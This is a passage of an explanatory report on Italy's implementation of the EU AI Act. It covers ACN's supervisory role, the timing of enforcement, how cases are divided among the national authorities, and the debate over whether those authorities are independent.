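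Article 14 of the draft put ACN in charge of the register. This suits ACN better than most of its new work because it already supervises many infrastructure operators under NIS2. Entries would include the information listed in Annex VIII of the Act, such as the provider's identity and the system's purpose. ACN's director general must set the details by decree, in agreement with AgID. ACN must also share information with the Prime Minister's Military Adviser, who is Italy's contact point for the resilience of critical services. Registration is one of the postponed high-risk duties, so ACN has until December 2027 to get the register working.

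### ACN's enforcement so far

In Italy, the transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, but ACN could not fine breaches of them until the decree took effect on 23 October, nearly twelve weeks later. Fabi (2026), in *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*, listed fines of up to 7% of turnover alongside the duties that businesses would face from 2 August. Italian law does not allow an administrative penalty for conduct that took place before the penalty existed. A company whose chatbot passed for a human in September is therefore probably safe from a fine if it corrected the chatbot before 23 October, but not if it carried on.

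ACN's remit has grown since then. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems used to create non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material (Tremolada, 2026, *Ai Act, cosa è cambiato dal 2 dicembre?*). The transition period for marking synthetic content also ended that day for systems already on the market before 2 August. Either rule could plausibly lead to a first case, since an investigator can often tell from outside whether an app undresses people in photographs or a generated image lacks a marking.

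It is unconfirmed whether ACN has opened a case, carried out an inspection or imposed a fine under the AI Act, or whether it has set up a dedicated unit for this work or issued its complaints procedure. It is also unconfirmed whether the Prime Minister has adopted the inspection regulation. A fine by early December would have been very quick, because ACN had held the power for only six weeks and must hear the company first. ACN's earlier work on AI was mostly about security. In November 2023 it co-signed international guidelines on secure AI development, led by the British and American cybersecurity agencies. The guidelines advise developers on protecting models and data from attackers, and would be of little help to an inspector investigating why a hiring program discriminates against mothers.

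## Which authority handles which case, and whether the agencies are independent

ACN supervises every AI system in Italy that the AI Act or the decree does not assign to another authority. Article 5 of the draft decree listed the exceptions, and Articles 8 and 9 covered the systems on which ACN must work with another body. The final decree keeps this division, according to Studio Cataldi.

| Case | Authority | Reason |
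|---|---|---|
| Hiring software used by a supermarket | ACN | No exception applies |
| A bank's credit scoring of a loan applicant | Bank of Italy | High-risk financial use |
| Pricing of a person's life or health insurance | IVASS | High-risk insurance use |
| Pricing of car insurance | ACN, with IVASS | Not high-risk |
| A bank's ordinary chatbot | ACN, with the Bank of Italy | Not high-risk |
| A bank's hiring software | ACN, with the Bank of Italy | High-risk, but not part of a financial service |
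| Police facial recognition | Garante | Article 74(8) of the AI Act |
| A shop's facial recognition | ACN | Biometrics outside policing |
| A medical device containing AI | ACN, with the Ministry of Health | Regulated product |
| A general-purpose AI model | EU AI Office | Enforced at EU level |

### Banks, insurers and the missing role for CONSOB

The financial supervisors have narrow roles. Article 74(6) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that financial institutions sell or use in direct connection with a financial service. Annex III lists only two such uses: judging whether a person is creditworthy, and assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance. The explanatory report in Senato della Repubblica assigns the creditworthiness systems to the Bank of Italy and the insurance systems to IVASS.

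CONSOB, the securities regulator, currently has no high-risk systems to supervise. Article 5 of the draft gave it supervision of those used in investment services, but Annex III of the EU AI Act lists none. An app that recommends shares, for example, is not on the list. This power will have no effect unless the EU adds such a use. Until then, CONSOB can issue guidelines and help ACN with other AI systems at the firms it regulates.

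Under Article 17 of the draft, the financial supervisors could use their powers only against financial institutions. The long list of these in Article 1 included crypto-asset firms and the post office's banking arm, but not software companies or credit bureaus. If a bank rejected a loan applicant because of a score from software it had bought, the Bank of Italy would supervise the bank, but ACN would apparently have to deal with the software company. If the fault were in the training data, the Bank of Italy might hear about the problem but have no power over the company that could fix it.

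The draft let the Arbitro Bancario Finanziario, an existing out-of-court body for disputes with banks, hear loan applicants' claims that a bank's credit scoring broke the AI Act. It provided no equivalent for rejected job applicants.

### Police, borders, courts and elections

For high-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and elections, Article 74(8) requires a data protection authority or another body with the same guarantees of independence. ACN lacks those guarantees. Law 132/2025 only preserved the Garante's existing powers, but the draft decree expressly named the Garante as the market surveillance authority in these fields. A translation program that police officers use is not high-risk, so ACN supervises it in cooperation with the Garante. According to *Italy's AI framework* (Fragala, 2026), a separate text, Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, contains the rules on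 when the police may use AI.

The draft was less clear about practices that the AI Act bans, such as predicting solely from someone's personality traits that they will commit a crime. Article 74(8) refers to high-risk systems, and the relevant entries in Annex III cover only uses that the law permits. A literal reading would, oddly, leave a banned police system to ACN, a government agency, while the Garante supervised the lawful ones. The August version specified the Garante's powers over law enforcement, migration and border control, and may have closed this gap.

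The Garante also keeps its data protection powers over all the systems in the table. In the Turin hiring case, ACN would examine the program under the AI Act, while the Garante could examine how the supermarket handled applicants' personal data.

### Products, general-purpose models and platforms

For most regulated products, the AI Act by default makes the authority already responsible for the product check its AI too. Italy used an option in Article 74(3) to choose ACN instead, on condition that ACN coordinates with the product's authority. For example, if a program that reads X-rays missed tumours more often in women than in men, ACN and the Ministry of Health would investigate together. ACN, which has little experience with medical devices, could use the ministry's staff and local offices. A product authority that suspects a device contains AI covered by the Act must promptly tell ACN.

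The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so ACN cannot fine OpenAI under the AI Act over the model behind ChatGPT. Article 75 also gives the AI Office powers over a finished system if the same company developed the system and its model. This includes ChatGPT but not a bank's chatbot built on OpenAI's model. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have made its powers over such systems exclusive and extended them to AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The exact boundary depends on the amended Article 75.

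AGCOM keeps its role under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but it is not a market surveillance authority under the AI Act. If a deepfake of a politician spreads on an Italian video site, AGCOM can look at how the site handled reports about it, while ACN can look at whether the company that made the video generator marked its output as artificial. For the largest platforms, the Commission does most of what AGCOM would otherwise do.

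### How the authorities settle overlaps

The authorities are meant to settle most overlaps by agreement. The draft relied on Article 15 of Law 241/1990, which lets public bodies make formal agreements about shared tasks. For example, ACN and the Bank of Italy could agree on which of them first questions a bank about its chatbot.

If ACN and a product authority both claim a case, or both decline it, the Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy (MIMIT) convenes a technical table where the administrations involved can discuss a single case or a whole category of products. The table is meant to help them agree, and the draft did not provide for what happens if they fail.

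This procedure covers only products. For a dispute between ACN and the Garante, or between ACN and the Bank of Italy, the draft offered only cooperation agreements and the Coordination Committee, where the heads of ACN and AgID sit with the head of the Department for Digital Transformation. Under Article 12 of the draft, the committee could give common guidance on the authorities' agreements and guidelines, but it could not decide which authority takes a case. The two agencies had to tell it about the agreements they made. The committee's limited power protects the Garante, which has no seat, from being outvoted by government officials, but a deadlock could end up in court.

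Article 19 of Law 132/2025 creates a separate coordination committee of ministers or their delegates. It steers public bodies and foundations that work on digital innovation and AI, and promotes AI research and adoption, according to the record of the final Senate debate (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). It has no part in deciding which authority supervises a system.

### The independence objection

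The objection to Italy's choice of agencies runs as follows:

1. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias".
2. AgID and ACN answer to the government.
3. Public bodies are among those they supervise.
4. The government can therefore influence the supervision of its own AI systems, so Italy may not meet the requirement.

Whether the agencies comply with Article 70 depends largely on what "independently" means there. It could describe conduct, requiring only that an agency decide each case on the evidence, or status, requiring also that the law protect the agency from political pressure. The Court of Justice of the EU gave the second reading some support in 2010, in a case about Germany's data protection authorities. It held that the independence of a public body normally means a status that lets it act without instructions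 or pressure, and that the mere risk of political influence was enough for a breach.

However, the rule in the German case required "complete independence", and Article 70 does not. Article 74(8) of the AI Act is also much stricter than Article 70. It refers to a directive under which the authority's members serve for at least four years, may not take instructions from anyone and can lose their posts only on narrow grounds. The authority must also have its own staff and budget. If Article 70 already required all this of every authority, there would have been little reason to impose it separately for policing and justice. Article 70 therefore probably allows a government agency to do the job, as long as the government stays out of individual cases.

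Both agencies answer to the government. The Prime Minister supervises AgID, can dismiss ACN's director general, and adopts the regulation on how ACN inspects, although ACN proposes it. But setting an agency's priorities is different from telling it to drop an investigation. Articles 4 to 16 of the draft, which set out the agencies' roles and powers, neither allowed nor forbade the government to give such instructions. A sentence forbidding them would have been easy to add and would have answered much of the objection about independence.

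The point about public bodies is true, but it applies to fewer cases than it first seems. The AI Act treats a public authority that uses AI as a deployer, like any company. The Garante supervises most of the uses in which the state has the greatest power over people, such as policing and border control. ACN still supervises AI that public bodies use to assess welfare claims, mark exams or prioritise emergency calls. Suppose the social security institute, INPS, wrongly cuts people's benefits because of a faulty AI program. ACN would have to order a correction that embarrasses the government, even though the Prime Minister can dismiss ACN's director general.

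The objection is strongest in cases like this one. The government usually has less reason to interfere in a case involving a private company, though it might want to protect a large employer or a company it partly owns. ACN can still act impartially in all these cases, but a citizen who loses a complaint against a ministry has little way of knowing whether ACN did.

### What the critics and the government have argued

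It is not entirely clear how far the European Commission shares the objection. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe*, the Commission stressed in its detailed opinion of November 2024 that supervisors need full functional and operational independence, and gave the Garante as an example. Independence may have been a secondary point, however, because Burelli names two other provisions of the bill, Articles 5(1)(d) and 23, as the subject of the opinion, before turning to four further possible breaches of the AI Act. Choosing the Garante largely answers the Commission if it meant only the authorities in policing and justice, but the law did little to respond if it meant ACN's work in general.

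The Garante had an interest in the outcome. In March 2024 it told Parliament and the government that it had the competence and independence to apply the AI Act itself. In a later submission to the Chamber, it said it had commented on the original bill at a Senate hearing in July 2024 and in an opinion on 2 August (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025).

By July 2026 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali was no longer contesting the choice of agencies. Its *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026) approved the draft decree on four conditions, all concerning the Garante's own role. The Garante wanted the power to issue guidelines, its usual penalty procedure, including the rules on where the money from fines goes, and a place in sandbox projects that use personal data. It also asked the government to clarify whether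 the state is directly responsible for the assessments the Garante will carry out as a notified body. That role poses a problem, because the Garante may later have to investigate a police system that it approved. The Garante added that its funding was already insufficient, so its greater independence would not guarantee more inspections.

Teresa Numerico, a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre University, made the broadest criticism. In evidence to the Chamber's transport committee on 21 July (Numerico, 2026, *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421*), she warned that controllers and controlled are not properly separated when the agencies check the executive on which their leadership depends. She wanted a single autonomous agency that would consult the other authorities but make the decisions itself. The Democratic Party's deputies had also called for a single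 independent authority.

Numerico is right about the conflict of interest, but she goes too far in saying that the AI Act provides for a single agency, since Article 70 lets a country divide the work. AgID supervises certifiers and ACN supervises AI systems, so their powers are usually easy to tell apart, though she predicts disputes because she considers them similar. Her warning that so many authorities will lead to delays and litigation is more convincing for a case like the credit score the bank bought, which could involve ACN, the Bank of Italy and the Garante. A single agency would not remove all of these overlaps, because the Garante would still enforce data protection law.

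The government's explanatory report presents the choice of agencies as a consequence of Law 132/2025. Its explanation of the articles on the authorities does not address the objection that the agencies lack independence. The report justifies the financial supervisors' role by their specialist knowledge, and the same argument supports using ACN, which already inspected companies. Cost probably mattered too, because Article 27 of the law rules out new public spending, which would have made it hard to set up a new authority. These are reasonable grounds for using existing bodies, but they do not explain why the government could not have added stronger protections for the agencies' decisions. Denmark also gave a government agency a leading role under the AI Act.

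Parliament and the decree both kept ACN and AgID as the AI authorities. The main change affecting independence was to name the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, expressly as the authority for policing, borders, justice and elections, which Article 74(8) of the EU AI Act practically required anyway. It is unconfirmed whether the final text met the Garante's four conditions.

The Commission could still bring infringement proceedings against Italy. A company that ACN fines could also challenge the agency's independence in an Italian court, which could ask the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 70. People affected by a public body's AI system have the most reason to worry, but they may have no decision to challenge if ACN never opens a case.
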